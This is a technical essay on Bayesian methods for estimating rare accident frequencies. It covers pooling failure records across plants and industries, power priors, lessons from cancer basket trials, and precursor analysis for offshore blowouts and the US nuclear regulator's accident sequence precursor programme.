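Wider pools have more known differences between their members. *Bayesian Analysis of Piping Leak Frequency Using OECD/NEA Data* (2010) uses pipe leaks at US nuclear plants, recorded in a database of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, to build a generic distribution for a group of similar plants, then updates it with the record of one plant. It attributes the variation between plants to differences in construction, operation and maintenance. An engineer could name such differences between any two plants, but the plants can still be treated as exchangeable as long as nobody can tell in advance which one the differences favour. *Empirical Bayes methodology for estimating equipment failure rates* applies a similar idea to power generation, where databases pool data on common equipment within and between organisations with similar operating environments.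 Both approaches depend mainly on the assumption that the pooled members are similar, which the model cannot test if dissimilar plants are left out.

#### Different kinds of event

A pool can also consist of different events on one system. In *Estimating Rate of Occurrence of Rare Events with Empirical Bayes*, Quigley, Bedford and Walls studied 59 types of event in the passenger derailment part of the UK railways' safety risk model. These events occurred 66 times in six years, and 54 per cent of the types had no occurrences. The gamma distribution fitted to the pool has a shape of 0.43 and a rate parameter of 595 million miles, which gives each type's own record a weight of 0.72 or 0.76, depending on its mileage. A type with no occurrences in 1.54 billion miles has an estimated rate of one per five billion miles, a little over a quarter of the pool's average.

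The case for exchangeability is weaker here, because railway engineers know that some causes of derailment are more common than others. Quigley and his co-authors tested the fit of the negative binomial distribution and could not reject it at the 1 per cent level. With 66 events, this is weak evidence about the shape of the population, and it cannot show whether the types belong together. They also repeated the analysis with smaller pools split by annual mileage, which is easy to split on but not obviously related to the causes of derailments.

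#### Rich and poor countries

Eckle and Burgherr (2013), in *Bayesian Data Analysis of Severe Fatal Accident Risk in the Oil Chain*, chose their groups in advance. They studied oil industry accidents with at least five deaths in nine activities, from exploration to petrol stations, and estimated the risks separately for members and non-members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Membership is a proxy for regulation, equipment and training, which are harder to measure. Within each group, the model shares information across stages and modes of transport.

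Their model has a Poisson distribution for the number of accidents and a generalised Pareto distribution for the number of deaths. If *c* sets the scale and ξ the heaviness of the tail, the chance that an accident with at least five deaths causes more than *s* is

(1 + ξ(*s* − 5)/*c*)^(−1/ξ)

This formula allows estimates for accidents worse than any on record, but they depend heavily on ξ, which must be inferred from the few largest accidents. Pooling helps most with estimating such a parameter, but also does the most harm if the pool is wrong. Eckle and Burgherr found substantial differences between activities in frequency, severity and trend, which a single rate for the oil industry would have hidden. They concluded that the risks need detailed analysis.

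#### Different industries

El-Ghariani, Khan and colleagues (2017), in *Major accident modelling using spare data*, went further and proposed combining data from different regions, operating conditions and sectors, such as chemical plants, nuclear plants and mines. Their hierarchical model treats each source's rate as a draw from a population. They apply the method to an offshore accident and feed the results into a bow-tie diagram, which links an accident's causes to its possible consequences through the safety barriers between them. They report better estimates than traditional statistics provide when data are sparse. The thesis behind the paper, *Modeling Rare Events Under Uncertainties* (El-Gheriani, 2017; the two spell the name differently), also covers a ship's collision with an iceberg and the grounding of a platform under tow. In it, El-Gheriani warns that simply averaging data across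 sources gives misleading results.

The thesis uses predictive distributions for the basic events. This is the right choice for a platform that contributed no data to the pool, because a predictive distribution describes a new member of the population and so includes the spread between sources. For lost offsite power, it ranges from 0.02 to 0.2 a year, much wider than the interval for one common rate, so the paper's claim to give a "precise value" for the failure rate should be treated with caution.

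Sectors create a further difficulty, because sources from the same sector are likely to resemble one another. A model that allows for this adds a level:

ln λᵢⱼ = m + sⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here *s*ⱼ is the effect of sector *j* and εᵢⱼ is the difference between source *i* and its sector. Ten sources from three sectors provide only three observations of how sectors differ, so treating all ten as exchangeable would understate the uncertainty about the population. For an offshore platform, the difference between sectors contributes the most uncertainty, and three sectors are too few to estimate its size without a strong prior.

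### Rescaling the sources to make them alike

Experts may know how the members of a pool differ even when they cannot estimate any of the rates. *Merging Expert and Empirical Data for Rare Event Frequency Estimation* (Quigley, Hardman and colleagues, 2010) uses this knowledge to adjust the pool instead of dividing it. The work grew out of risk studies of railways, power plants and explosives storage. An earlier review counted 79 explosives incidents on the UK mainland between 1950 and 1997, only 16 of them in storage. Dividing such a record by type of explosive and type of incident leaves most categories empty.

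The expert gives each process a homogenisation factor *h*ᵢ, which states how frequent its events are relative to the others. Only ratios are needed, so the expert can compare two processes at a time. The factor multiplies the exposure, and a process expected to fail ten times as often counts as having run ten times as long. With a population of gamma(*a*, *b*) for the adjusted rates, the estimate is

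*h*ᵢ(*a* + *x*ᵢ) / (*b* + *h*ᵢ*t*)

Suppose an engineer judges that a coastal site loses offsite power twice as often as a typical one. If the site has had no losses in 10.1 years and the population distribution stays at gamma(2.1, 23), the estimate is 2 × 2.1/(23 + 20.2), or 0.097 losses a year, compared with 0.063 without the factor. The prior mean doubles, but its weight falls from 0.69 to 0.53 because ten years without a loss are less likely at a site with a higher expected rate.

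Adjusting for known differences narrows the remaining spread and so increases borrowing. If a pool contains equal numbers of processes with factors of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, an analyst who ignores the factors will fit a population worth less than a third as many failures as the adjusted one.

The estimates then depend on the expert's judgement. Quigley and colleagues show that, in a large pool, an error that multiplies every factor by the same amount has no effect on the estimates, because the fitted population adjusts to cancel it. Errors that differ between processes do matter. In simulations with 8, 48 and 96 processes, they compared five experts: one who was always right, one who set the factors too high, one who set them too low, one who was right about half the processes and one who guessed at random. The expert who overstated the rates did nearly as well as the perfect one, and the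 expert who understated them did consistently badly. The half-right expert did about as badly as the random one, which fits poorly with the paper's description of the method as robust.

The advantage of overstating rates may come partly from the design of the simulations, which set both *b* and the exposure to one. This gives a process's own record a weight of *h*/(1 + *h*), which is already 0.91 at a factor of 10. For a given *a*, raising the factor from 10 to 100 increases the estimate by about 9 per cent, while cutting it from 10 to 1 reduces the estimate by 45 per cent. An exaggerated factor would do more harm with shorter records, for which pooling matters more.

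### Giving less weight to doubtful sources

When analysts know that sources differ but not by how much, they can give the borrowed evidence less weight than the target system's own. Vedros (2014), in *System Initiating Event Frequency Estimation using Uncertain Data*, does this by judgement for a new safety system with no operating history. In his example, which uses invented figures, the mean frequencies per million years are 4.4 from the record of a similar system, 89 from a sum of component failure rates, and 14 from a published study of one failure mechanism. Weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give a mean of 41 per million years, of which the component sum contributes 87 per cent.

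Vedros says the weights are subjective and analysts should justify them in the documentation. He fits a single lognormal distribution to the combined result so that analysts can update it later with the system's own performance. But at these frequencies, the system would need to run for thousands of years before its record could correct for a bad weight.

#### Power priors

A power prior discounts the outside data, rather than the finished estimate, by raising their likelihood to a power *a*₀ between 0 and 1. Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced the general form in 2000. For Poisson counts, this multiplies both the outside failures and the outside exposure by *a*₀. The table shows this method applied to the site with no losses of offsite power in 10.1 years. The calculation starts from the Jeffreys prior and uses the other 22 records as outside data, which contain 29 losses in about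 322 years.

| Power *a*₀ | Losses borrowed | Posterior mean (per year) | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.0002 to 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.080 | 0.024 to 0.16 |
| 1 | 29 | 0.089 | 0.064 to 0.12 |

Even a tenth of the outside evidence moves the mean most of the way to the pooled rate, because the site has no losses of its own.

A spread between systems implies a particular discount. For one outside record with *x*₀ failures, the variance of the estimated log rate is about 1/*x*₀. If log rates have standard deviation σ across the population, the rates of two systems differ on the log scale with variance 2σ². The outside record therefore locates the target's log rate with variance 1/*x*₀ + 2σ², the same precision as a record of this many failures from the target itself:

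1 / (1/*x*₀ + 2σ²)

For loss of offsite power, σ is about 0.62, so five losses at another site provide about as much information as one loss at the target site. A hundred losses at that other site are equivalent to only 1.3 at the target, and more data from there cannot raise that figure.

#### Letting each system leave the pool

The analyst can also let the data influence the discount. For one system, a mixture prior can do this by putting a weight of, say, 0.8 on the population distribution and the rest on a much vaguer one. Exchangeable-or-not models, which Beat Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed in 2016 for early cancer trials, extend this to the whole pool. Each system has some probability of belonging to the population and otherwise has its own vague prior. The model jointly estimates the population distribution and which systems belong to it.

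With the industry prior and the constrained noninformative prior as the two mixture components, eight losses of offsite power in ten years reduce the probability that a site belongs to the population from 0.8 to 0.29. The estimated rate is 0.48 a year, compared with 0.31 if the site were assumed to belong. For the site with no losses in 10.1 years, the probability falls only from 0.8 to 0.76, and the estimated rate falls from 0.063 to 0.056. As with the mixture that guarded against an optimistic expert, the protection takes effect only after failures.

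### What cancer trials show about borrowing

Medical researchers have studied the risks of borrowing information between groups most closely in basket trials, which give one drug to patients with different cancers that share a genetic mutation. Each cancer type may have only ten or twenty patients, so statisticians have proposed hierarchical models that share information about response rates between types.

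A 2015 trial of vemurafenib by David Hyman and colleagues shows that a shared mutation can be a poor reason to pool tumour types. All the tumours had a mutation in the BRAF gene. The drug shrank 8 of 19 lung cancers and 6 of 14 cases of two rare blood-cell disorders, but none of the 10 colorectal cancers treated with vemurafenib alone. Hyman and colleagues assessed the types separately. Across the other four tumour types that received the drug alone, about 35 per cent of patients responded, and a prior with that mean and the weight of ten patients would have put the estimated response rate for colorectal cancer at 18 per cent. Laboratory work had already shown in 2012 that colorectal cancer cells can bypass the drug through another growth signal, so there was a known reason not to treat the types as exchangeable.

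A small calculation shows how borrowing affects errors. Suppose a trial tests a drug in five tumour types, with 20 patients each. In each type, 10 per cent of patients respond if the drug is inactive and 30 per cent if it is active. The analyst declares the drug active in a type if the estimated response rate is at least 20 per cent. The pooled estimate gives equal weight to the type's own result and the average of the other four.

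| True state of the type and the other four | Declared active, own data only | Declared active, half-weight pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive, others inactive | 13% | 1% |
| Inactive, others active | 13% | 51% |
| Active, others active | 89% | 97% |
| Active, others inactive | 89% | 51% |

Pooling reduces errors when all five types are alike but increases them when one differs. If only one type is inactive, pooling raises its false-positive rate from 13 to 51 per cent. The corresponding mistake with failure records is to declare an unreliable plant acceptable because the other plants in the pool are reliable.

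A full hierarchical model would estimate the weight from the data instead of fixing it at one half, but five types give little information about the spread. Boris Freidlin and Edward Korn examined this problem in 2013 for trials with up to ten subgroups and concluded that the results usually contain too little information to show whether borrowing is appropriate.

Exchangeable-or-not models face the same limit. Suppose the population of active types has a mean response of 30 per cent and the weight of 20 patients, and the model gives each type an even chance of belonging to it or of having a flat prior. An inactive type will most often have two responses among 20 patients. That result has a probability of 6.3 per cent under the population and 4.8 per cent under the flat prior, so the model raises the type's chance of membership to 57 per cent. The model lowers an inactive type's chance of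 membership only if the type has one response or none.

Trial designers can control false positives by raising the threshold for the pooled estimate. In the five-type example, raising it from 20 to 25 per cent brings the false-positive rate for one inactive type among four active ones back to about 14 per cent. But the chance of detecting an active type when all five are active then falls to 82 per cent, below the 89 per cent from analysing each type separately. Annette Kopp-Schneider and colleagues showed in 2020 that, for standard tests, borrowing cannot increase the chance of detecting a real effect if the false-positive rate must stay controlled whatever the true effects are. Borrowing therefore helps only when there is good reason to believe that some combinations, such as one inactive type among four active ones, are improbable.

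## Using precursors to estimate the accidents they precede

An analyst with too few accidents at one plant can also use data on the plant's precursors, which are less severe events that can lead to a major accident. In oil wells, for example, kicks, in which fluid from the rock pushes into the well, are far more common than blowouts, in which the fluid escapes uncontrolled. A kick becomes a blowout only if the crew fails to control it and the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades on the wellhead, then fails to seal the well.

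### Estimating each link in the chain

The rate of major accidents is the rate of precursors multiplied by the probability that each remaining barrier fails:

λ(major) = λ(precursor) × p₁ × p₂ × …

Each *p* is conditional on everything before it. For example, *p*₂ is the probability that the second barrier fails given that a precursor has occurred and the first barrier has failed. This probability may differ from the second barrier's failure rate in routine tests.

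Every link can have its own two-level model, with a gamma population for the precursor rates and a beta population for each barrier. Suppose a unit has had *x*₀ precursors in exposure *t*, of which *x*₁ got past the first barrier and *x*₂ got past both. Its estimated accident rate is

(a₀ + *x*₀)/(b₀ + *t*) × (a₁ + *x*₁)/(a₁ + b₁ + *x*₀) × (a₂ + *x*₂)/(a₂ + b₂ + *x*₁)

where each pair of *a* and *b* describes the population for that link. The amount of borrowing differs along the chain. Precursors are common, so the unit's own record may determine the first factor, but few events reach the last barrier, and the population largely determines the last factor.

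An invented example shows how this works. A group of similar units has had 40 precursors in 1,000 unit-years. The first barrier failed in 3 of the 40, and the second barrier stopped all 3, so there has been no major accident. The table applies Jeffreys priors, gamma(0.5, 0) for the rate and beta(0.5, 0.5) for each barrier:

| Link | Record | Raw estimate | Posterior mean | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
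|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precursors per year | 40 in 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.0405 | 16% |
| First barrier fails | 3 in 40 | 0.075 | 0.085 | 51% |
| Second barrier fails | 0 in 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 118% |

The product of the three means is about 4.3 major accidents per 10,000 unit-years. Changing only the prior for the last barrier to beta(1, 1), which is flat between 0 and 1, raises the estimate to 6.9. A beta(0.05, 0.95) prior, which has a mean of 5 per cent and the weight of one demand, lowers it to 0.43. Each of the three priors carries the weight of only one or two demands, yet the estimates differ by a factor of 16, so the prior still determines the estimate for the rarest tier.

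As with any record that contains no failures, only a failure would bring the estimates close together, and in this chain a failure of the last barrier is the major accident.

The estimated accident rate also depends on how the analyst draws the diagram. If the analyst adds a third barrier that no event has ever reached, the Jeffreys prior alone gives it a failure probability of one half, and the estimate falls from 4.3 to 2.2 per 10,000 unit-years.

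### What the precursors add

The product of the raw estimates for the links is 40/1,000 × 3/40 × 0/3. The intermediate counts cancel and leave 0/1,000, the raw estimate from counting major accidents alone. If precursors arrive as a Poisson process, the number stopped at each barrier gives no information about the accident rate unless a prior connects the two. Applying the Jeffreys prior directly to zero accidents in 1,000 unit-years gives a mean of 5 accidents per 10,000 unit-years, and the whole chain gives 4.3. The standard deviation is about 1.4 times the mean in both cases.

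Pooling helps when a link has evidence from outside the chain. Suppose that tests of the second barrier at many plants support a beta(1, 99) population distribution for its failure probability, with a mean of 1 in 100 demands. Updating this with 0 failures in 3 demands gives a mean failure probability of 1/103, and the estimated accident rate falls to 0.34 per 10,000 unit-years. The tests add information missing from the accident record, provided that the barrier works as well in an emergency as it does in a test.

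Precursors can also distinguish between units that have had no accidents. Suppose the population means are 0.04 precursors a year, a 7.5 per cent chance that the first barrier fails and a 12.5 per cent chance that the second fails, with weights of 50 years, 20 demands and 4 demands respectively. A unit that has run for ten years with three precursors, one of which got past the first barrier, has an estimated rate of 9.1 accidents per 10,000 years. A unit that has run for ten years with no precursors has an estimated rate of 3.1. Counting only major accidents would give both units the same estimate.

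### Blowouts in the Gulf of Mexico

The Deepwater Horizon blowout of April 2010 killed 11 people and led engineers to apply precursor methods offshore. *Precursor Analysis for Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling*, which proposes adapting the nuclear method to drilling, notes that the historical record contained few large spills and none close to Deepwater Horizon's in size. Data on the events that lead up to blowouts are easier to find. Holand's *Reliability of Deepwater Subsea BOP Systems and Well Kicks* covers kicks and blowout-preventer failures at 259 wells where drilling began between 2007 and 2009, in water deeper than 2,000 feet. Its data come mainly from the activity reports that operators file with the US offshore regulator.

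With such data, an analyst can fit a population distribution to each link using many rigs, then update it with the near misses of one rig. A variant replaces the separate barrier probabilities with a multinomial distribution over all the possible outcomes of a precursor. In the invented example, 37 precursors stopped at the first barrier, 3 stopped at the second and none became an accident. Adding half an event to each outcome gives an accident share of 0.5/41.5 and an accident rate of 4.9 per 10,000 unit-years. This version directly estimates the share of precursors that end in an accident, so it does not assume that barriers fail independently, but with no accidents in the data, the numerator still comes from the prior.

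Yang, Khan and Lye (2013) compared a hierarchical Bayesian model with a conventional one in *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation*, using Deepwater Horizon as their case. They report that the hierarchical model uses sparse and indirect data more fully, allows for differences between sources and responds more strongly to changes in the precursor data.

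The hierarchical model's stronger response to a run of kicks is plausible because it can estimate from the data how much weight to give the prior, while a conventional model may keep a prior strong enough to outweigh the kicks. This response is useful for monitoring a rig, but it does not show that the estimated blowout frequency is accurate, since a model can react quickly and still give a frequency ten times too high. A single accident chosen for study after it happened cannot test the frequency either, because the analysts already know which barriers failed.

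In *Risk assessment of rare events*, Yang, Khan and colleagues (2015) also estimate consequences. They use information theory to find the most informative precursor, base the severity estimate on it, and combine severity with probability to get a risk estimate that they can update over time. This further assumes that a precursor that predicts accidents well also indicates how bad they would be. The assumption may not hold if, for example, a small kick and a large one are about equally likely to escape control but would release very different amounts of oil.

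### The US nuclear regulator's precursor programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a much longer record, because it has run its accident sequence precursor programme since 1979. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, traces the programme to a committee, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study, the first large risk assessment of nuclear power plants. In 1978 the committee urged the NRC to analyse precursors as they occurred, and the NRC set up the programme the following summer, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island damaged a reactor core.

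For the first report, analysts screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. They placed each one on an event tree, a diagram that starts with an initiating event and branches into success or failure at each safety function. Two sets of trees, one for each main reactor type, covered the whole industry. The initiating events were loss of the main feedwater that removes heat from the reactor, loss of offsite power, a small coolant leak, and a steam line break.

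The analysts calculated the frequencies of initiating events from plant records. For the safety functions, they rated each observed failure by the chance that operators could not correct it in time, according to the NRC's *RPA Meeting Minutes* (1983). They then divided the sum of the ratings by the estimated number of demands. For example, if a function failed three times in 800 demands, with ratings of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, its failure probability would be 1.6/800, or 0.2 per cent. Where the precursors gave no estimate, the analysts used other sources, such as the Reactor Safety Study. They therefore used complete rather than partial pooling across reactors for each link.

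The event tree then gave each precursor a conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the core. *An interpretation of accident precursor data* explains that a failure that occurred enters the calculation as the chance that the crew would not have recovered from it, while a failure that might have occurred enters at its ordinary random probability. Dividing the sum of the conditional core damage probabilities by the number of reactor-years gives an estimated frequency of core damage.

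#### How good were the first estimates?

The first report estimated 23 cases of severe core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, or about a one in five chance each year for a fleet of 100 reactors. The next report, on 1980 and 1981, found 58 precursors, or 29 a year, up from about 15, but estimated only 1.6 cases per 10,000 reactor-years. Sattison attributes the lower estimate to better reliability in some systems, extra protective features and less coupling between the failures in each event.

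The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations disputed the first figure. Its 1982 review judged the estimate thirty times too high, as the NRC (1983) noted in correspondence. The review had counted reactor-years into 1982 but no precursors from 1979 to 1982, which lowered its own estimate. It had also allowed for the expected effect of repairs after Three Mile Island and other accidents, so part of the gap arose because the first figure described the fleet before those repairs and the review's described it afterward. The review's third criticism, that the generic event trees did not adequately reflect the equipment in real plants, was stronger.

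The later accident record gives a rough test of these estimates. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) reports that US reactors ran for about 860 reactor-years before 1980, with one core damage accident, and then for about 3,440 without another. One accident in 860 reactor-years is 12 per 10,000, within a factor of two of the first report's estimate. If the first report's estimate had still applied after 1980, the chance of no further accident would have been about 1 in 2,700. The 1980–81 estimate would have given a 58 per cent chance, and the industry's implied figure of 0.8 per 10,000 a 77 per cent chance. The record confirms that the risk fell, but it can't show which of the two lower figures was closer.

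Wheatley and colleagues also applied the method to four regions, using precursors from their own database. The estimates are core damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, and the ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile:

| Region | Reactor-years | From major accidents | From other precursors |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, all years | 4,300 | 2.3 | 2.5 (1.4 to 3.6) |
| United States, since 1980 | 3,440 | none | 0.6 (0.4 to 0.8) |
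| North and Western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | none | 1.1 (0.7 to 1.5) |
| Japan, South Korea, India | 2,800 | 12.1 | 1.4 (0.7 to 2.1) |
| Eastern Europe | 2,300 | 4.3 | 4.8 (3.0 to 6.1) |

The figure for major accidents in Japan, Korea and India covers the three damaged reactors at Fukushima Daiichi and four events at the neighbouring Daini site, where one external power line survived the 2011 tsunami and operators kept control. For events outside the United States, the researchers converted severity scores on the International Nuclear Event Scale into conditional probabilities, which they call very imprecise. The ranges look narrow because they reflect the number and severity of precursors but not errors in the probabilities assigned to them.

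Some engineers object to any pooling because they consider each reactor unique. Wheatley and colleagues reply that most reactors belong to one generation, come from a few vendors and face similar dominant hazards, and that every major accident had precursors elsewhere. This argument supports an estimate for the whole fleet, which was their aim, but it gives weaker support for applying that estimate to a single reactor. They also did not test whether their regions are sensible groups.

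#### The Bayesian versions

In the simplest Bayesian treatment, the absence of accidents after many precursors raises the estimated reliability of the remaining barriers. Lewis (1984), in *Precursors in Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability*, factored the probability of a core melt into the probability of a precursor and the probability that the rest of the system fails. He took his prior from the Reactor Safety Study, and updating it with the number of precursors and the absence of any core melt lowered the estimate by a factor of two to four. If the precursor rate stays the same, a reduction of that size requires one to three times as many precursors as the number of demands to which the prior is equivalent.

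The result depended on what counted as a core melt. Inspections of Three Mile Island from 1985 on showed that about half of the core had melted. If Lewis had counted this as a failure of the remaining barriers, his estimate would have risen instead, unless his prior was equivalent to more than about a third of a failure.

Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, set out a Bayesian framework that uses both the failures and the successes of safety systems. They also proposed a retrospective measure, the posterior probability that at least one core damage accident would have occurred in a given period. With a gamma posterior for the accident rate, this is one minus the probability of no accident in the period, calculated with the same formula as Oconee 2's chance of another year without a shutdown. Non-specialists can understand this measure of how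 close the industry came to an accident, but any error in the conditional probabilities carries through to it.

#### The programme now

The programme has become stricter about what it counts. Under the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020), a precursor must normally raise the probability of core damage by at least one in a million or, if it began with an initiating event, have a conditional core damage probability at least that high. A significant precursor reaches at least one in 1,000. The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's 2020 list is from 2002, at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where corrosion had damaged the reactor vessel head and two emergency cooling functions may also have been degraded. The analysis gave that combination a value of 6 in 1,000.

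The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of offsite power, account for about 65 per cent of the total risk. If those two were equally severe and the other 72 shared the rest equally, the estimate of total risk would have a relative error of about 46 per cent, as large as that of a count of fewer than five events. Any inequality within either group would increase the error. The many mild precursors therefore do little to reduce the uncertainty, and a trend in their count may be a poor guide to the trend in risk.

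### Counting the same failure twice

Adding up conditional probabilities systematically overestimates the accident rate, as Johnson and Rasmuson showed. In the invented example, each of the 37 precursors stopped at the first barrier has a conditional probability of 0.085 × 0.125, or 1.1 per cent, and each of the three that got past it has a conditional probability of 12.5 per cent. The sum is 0.77 accidents in 1,000 unit-years, or 7.7 per 10,000, compared with 4.3 per 10,000 from the chain.

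The excess comes from counting the first barrier's failures twice. The values given to the 37 mild events already allow for the chance that the barrier would fail, and the three severe events are those in which it did. If an accident happens and the analyst gives it a value of one, it adds a third count. With *k* barriers, each unlikely to fail, the sum averages about *k* + 1 times the true rate when the analyst includes every precursor. A threshold that removes the mildest events reduces the excess.

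Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that the relief valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island might have closed under the same conditions, so giving the event a probability of one overstates what it shows about the future. They propose defining the starting condition of each precursor consistently and giving everything after it a probability below one.

Several statisticians have proposed corrected estimators. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares three of them with the plain sum on precursors from 1990 to 1993. Nobody knows the true frequency, so the comparison shows only how far the methods differ, and any claim about their bias rests on theory. The direct way to avoid double counting is to multiply along the chain, so that each observed failure enters only one link. The NRC's rules remove other kinds of double counting. For instance, when a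 reactor trips while equipment is already degraded, analysts take the higher of the two risk values instead of adding them.

### Barriers that fail together

Multiplying barrier probabilities from separate sources assumes that the barriers fail independently. A common cause, such as a flood or a maintenance error repeated on two pumps, can defeat several at once. Suppose two barriers each fail once in 100 demands. If they are independent, both fail once in 10,000. If a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables both, the probability of a double failure is

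0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108

which is eleven times higher. The common cause contributes almost all of it, so further improvements to either barrier alone would hardly help.

The accident can itself disable a barrier. Investigators found that the drill pipe in the Deepwater Horizon well had buckled inside the blowout preventer, so the cutting blades could not close properly. Tests with the pipe hanging straight would not have revealed this. The relevant data for the second barrier are then its few demands in real emergencies, not its many successful tests, so the analyst again has little data for the last step in the accident sequence.

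Differences between units create dependence between barriers even if no single event disables two of them. Suppose half the units are well run, with a rate of 1 on each of three links, and the other half are three times worse on every link. The average for each link is 2, and the product of the averages is 8, but the true average accident rate is (1 + 27)/2, or 14. Analysts who estimate each barrier from tests spread evenly across the units will get 8, whereas those who use actual precursors will get 14, because the poorly run units have more precursors and so contribute more of the demands.

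A hierarchical model can represent dependence between the links in an accident sequence by giving each unit correlated effects, one for each link, so that a high precursor rate also raises the estimated failure probabilities of its barriers. Bier and Yi (1995) addressed dependence for nuclear precursors in *A Bayesian method for analyzing dependencies in precursor data*. Yu, Khan and Veitch (2017) let the parameters of an offshore model depend on one another in *A flexible hierarchical Bayesian modeling technique for risk analysis of major accidents*. El-Gheriani calls the independence assumption in fault and event trees invalid and converts the trees into a Bayesian network, in which the probability of one event can depend on others.

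These methods can include dependence, but they don't supply the data to estimate it. A barrier that depends on three yes-or-no conditions needs eight probabilities instead of one. If it has faced three real demands, at least five of these have no data and must come from expert judgement. At a minimum, it is useful to report the accident rate with and without a plausible common cause.

Counting accidents also requires care when several share a cause. Wheatley and colleagues list five core damage accidents in 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, three of them at Fukushima Daiichi after one tsunami. Under international guidelines, older plants should have fewer than one such accident per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the expected number worldwide would be 1.5. The probability of five or more independent accidents would be about 2 per cent, but the probability of three or more, the count if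 Fukushima is treated as one event, would be 19 per cent. The record is therefore much harder to reconcile with the guideline if the Fukushima accidents are counted separately.

NRC analysts look for overlapping failures at a plant, which they call windowed events. They can miss some because they normally go back no more than a year through the plant's reports, and because plants do not usually have to report the failure of one part of a system with several redundant parts. Inspection reports supply some of the missing information.

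### Accidents that take another path

A precursor is informative only about accidents that it can lead to. Company managers were aboard the Deepwater Horizon on the day of the blowout to mark seven years without a lost-time injury, but preventing falls and crushed fingers is a different task from controlling a well. The National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) recommends using process safety incidents, in which a barrier or control has failed, as indicators because they are closer to the causes of major accidents.

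Even well-chosen precursors can miss some of the ways an accident can happen. Wheatley and colleagues point out that about 30 per cent of the more significant US precursors from 2000 to 2010 did not fit the NRC's risk models. The programme concentrated for decades on failures inside the plant, and the NRC did not add earthquakes to its models for all plants until 2017. Such a focus can leave out much of the risk. Events from Japan's 2011 earthquake and tsunami account for about 90 per cent of the core damage frequency estimated for Japan, South Korea and India, and without them the estimate is close to that for Western Europe.

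Analysts can guard against missing paths by using the chain only for the paths on the diagram and adding a separate term for the rest. In the invented example, a Jeffreys prior for accidents on any unlisted path, with none seen in 1,000 unit-years, adds 5 accidents per 10,000 unit-years, more than the 4.3 from the chain. A smaller allowance should have a reason, such as a search of other industries' accidents that found few unlisted paths. Analysts should use one term for all the missing paths, because each extra path with its own Jeffreys prior would add another half accident per 1,000 unit-years.

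The same difficulty arises in judging whether a safety measure works. In *Estimating treatment effects on rates of rare events using precursor data* (2019), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, a correspondent asks about child maltreatment, premature birth and sudden infant death, and worries that little evidence links researchers' proxies to these outcomes. The reply supports modelling precursor data and suggests a hierarchical model. Such a model could use many studies to estimate how the effect on precursors relates to the effect on the outcome. For a single study, however, the model cannot rule out that a measure prevents the mild events and leaves the severe ones untouched. If a new procedure halves the number of small kicks but not the number of large ones, which lead to most blowouts, the kick rate falls, the barriers appear to fail in a larger share of kicks, and the blowout rate barely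 changes.

### Reports that change with attention

People report more small events after a major accident, so an analyst who looks only at the number of reported precursors may conclude that an industry has become more dangerous when it has actually become safer. Records of AI incidents have the same problem.

Underreporting precursors does not always bias the estimated accident rate. Suppose that the 40 precursors recorded in the invented example were only half of those that occurred, but that staff reported all three failures of the first barrier. The true precursor rate is then twice the recorded rate and the first barrier's true failure probability about half the recorded one, so the estimated accident rate remains 4.3 per 10,000. But if the barrier probability comes from tests, as it must for the chain to add much information, missing half the precursors halves the estimated accident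 rate.

Nuclear plants have unusually strong safeguards against under-reporting. The law requires them to report specified events in a standard form, the NRC has resident inspectors at every site, and penalties for concealment are severe, so Sattison considers compliance almost complete. However, the NRC changed its reporting rule in 1984, and it has changed its screening criteria several times and its risk models repeatedly. The 1987 report was the first to apply the one-in-a-million threshold. Sattison therefore warns against inferring overall risk trends from the reports. He recommends fixed screening criteria and a system that can separate real progress from changes in the programme.

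The trend over 2015 to 2024 is easier to interpret, since the main criteria were more stable. Hunter found no significant trend in the number of precursors or in their total risk, and concluded that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight remain effective. However, the total risk is too uncertain to support a strong conclusion, because two events dominate it and a substantial change could go undetected. Hunter also notes that 16 precursors in the last three years involved emergency diesel generators, which ties the programme's record for a three-year period, but this trend is not statistically significant either.

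Offshore records have the same weakness, and their reporting system is less complete. Halim (2019) modelled the factors that contributed to incidents on the US outer continental shelf and found that their rates were not constant. The model was a power law, in which the expected number of events by time *t* is proportional to *t*^b, so *b* below one means improvement and *b* above one means deterioration. Design flaws and inadequate job safety analysis became less frequent, while most other factors became more frequent. More thorough investigations could produce the same pattern, since they list more contributing factors for the same incident. A model of the rate alone cannot distinguish this effect from a real change in safety. One check is to compare events that nobody could overlook, such as fires and evacuations, with those recorded only if someone chooses to write a report.

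## Shared failure records: counts, exposure and definitions

An analyst who pools records from several owners needs a shared definition of failure, a boundary specifying which parts belong to the system, and a complete failure count and measured exposure from each owner. If owners handle any of these differently, a hierarchical model can't separate differences in record-keeping from differences in reliability.

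Suppose two companies run identical compressors. In 10,000 hours, each has two faults in the compressor itself and two in the control unit that shuts it down. One company treats the control unit as part of the compressor and the other doesn't, so their raw rates are four and two failures per 10,000 hours. This difference comes only from the definitions, but it raises the model's estimate of the variation between companies, so the model pools their data less than it should.

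A complete count includes zeros. An owner's report of no failures is evidence only if the owner has searched its records.

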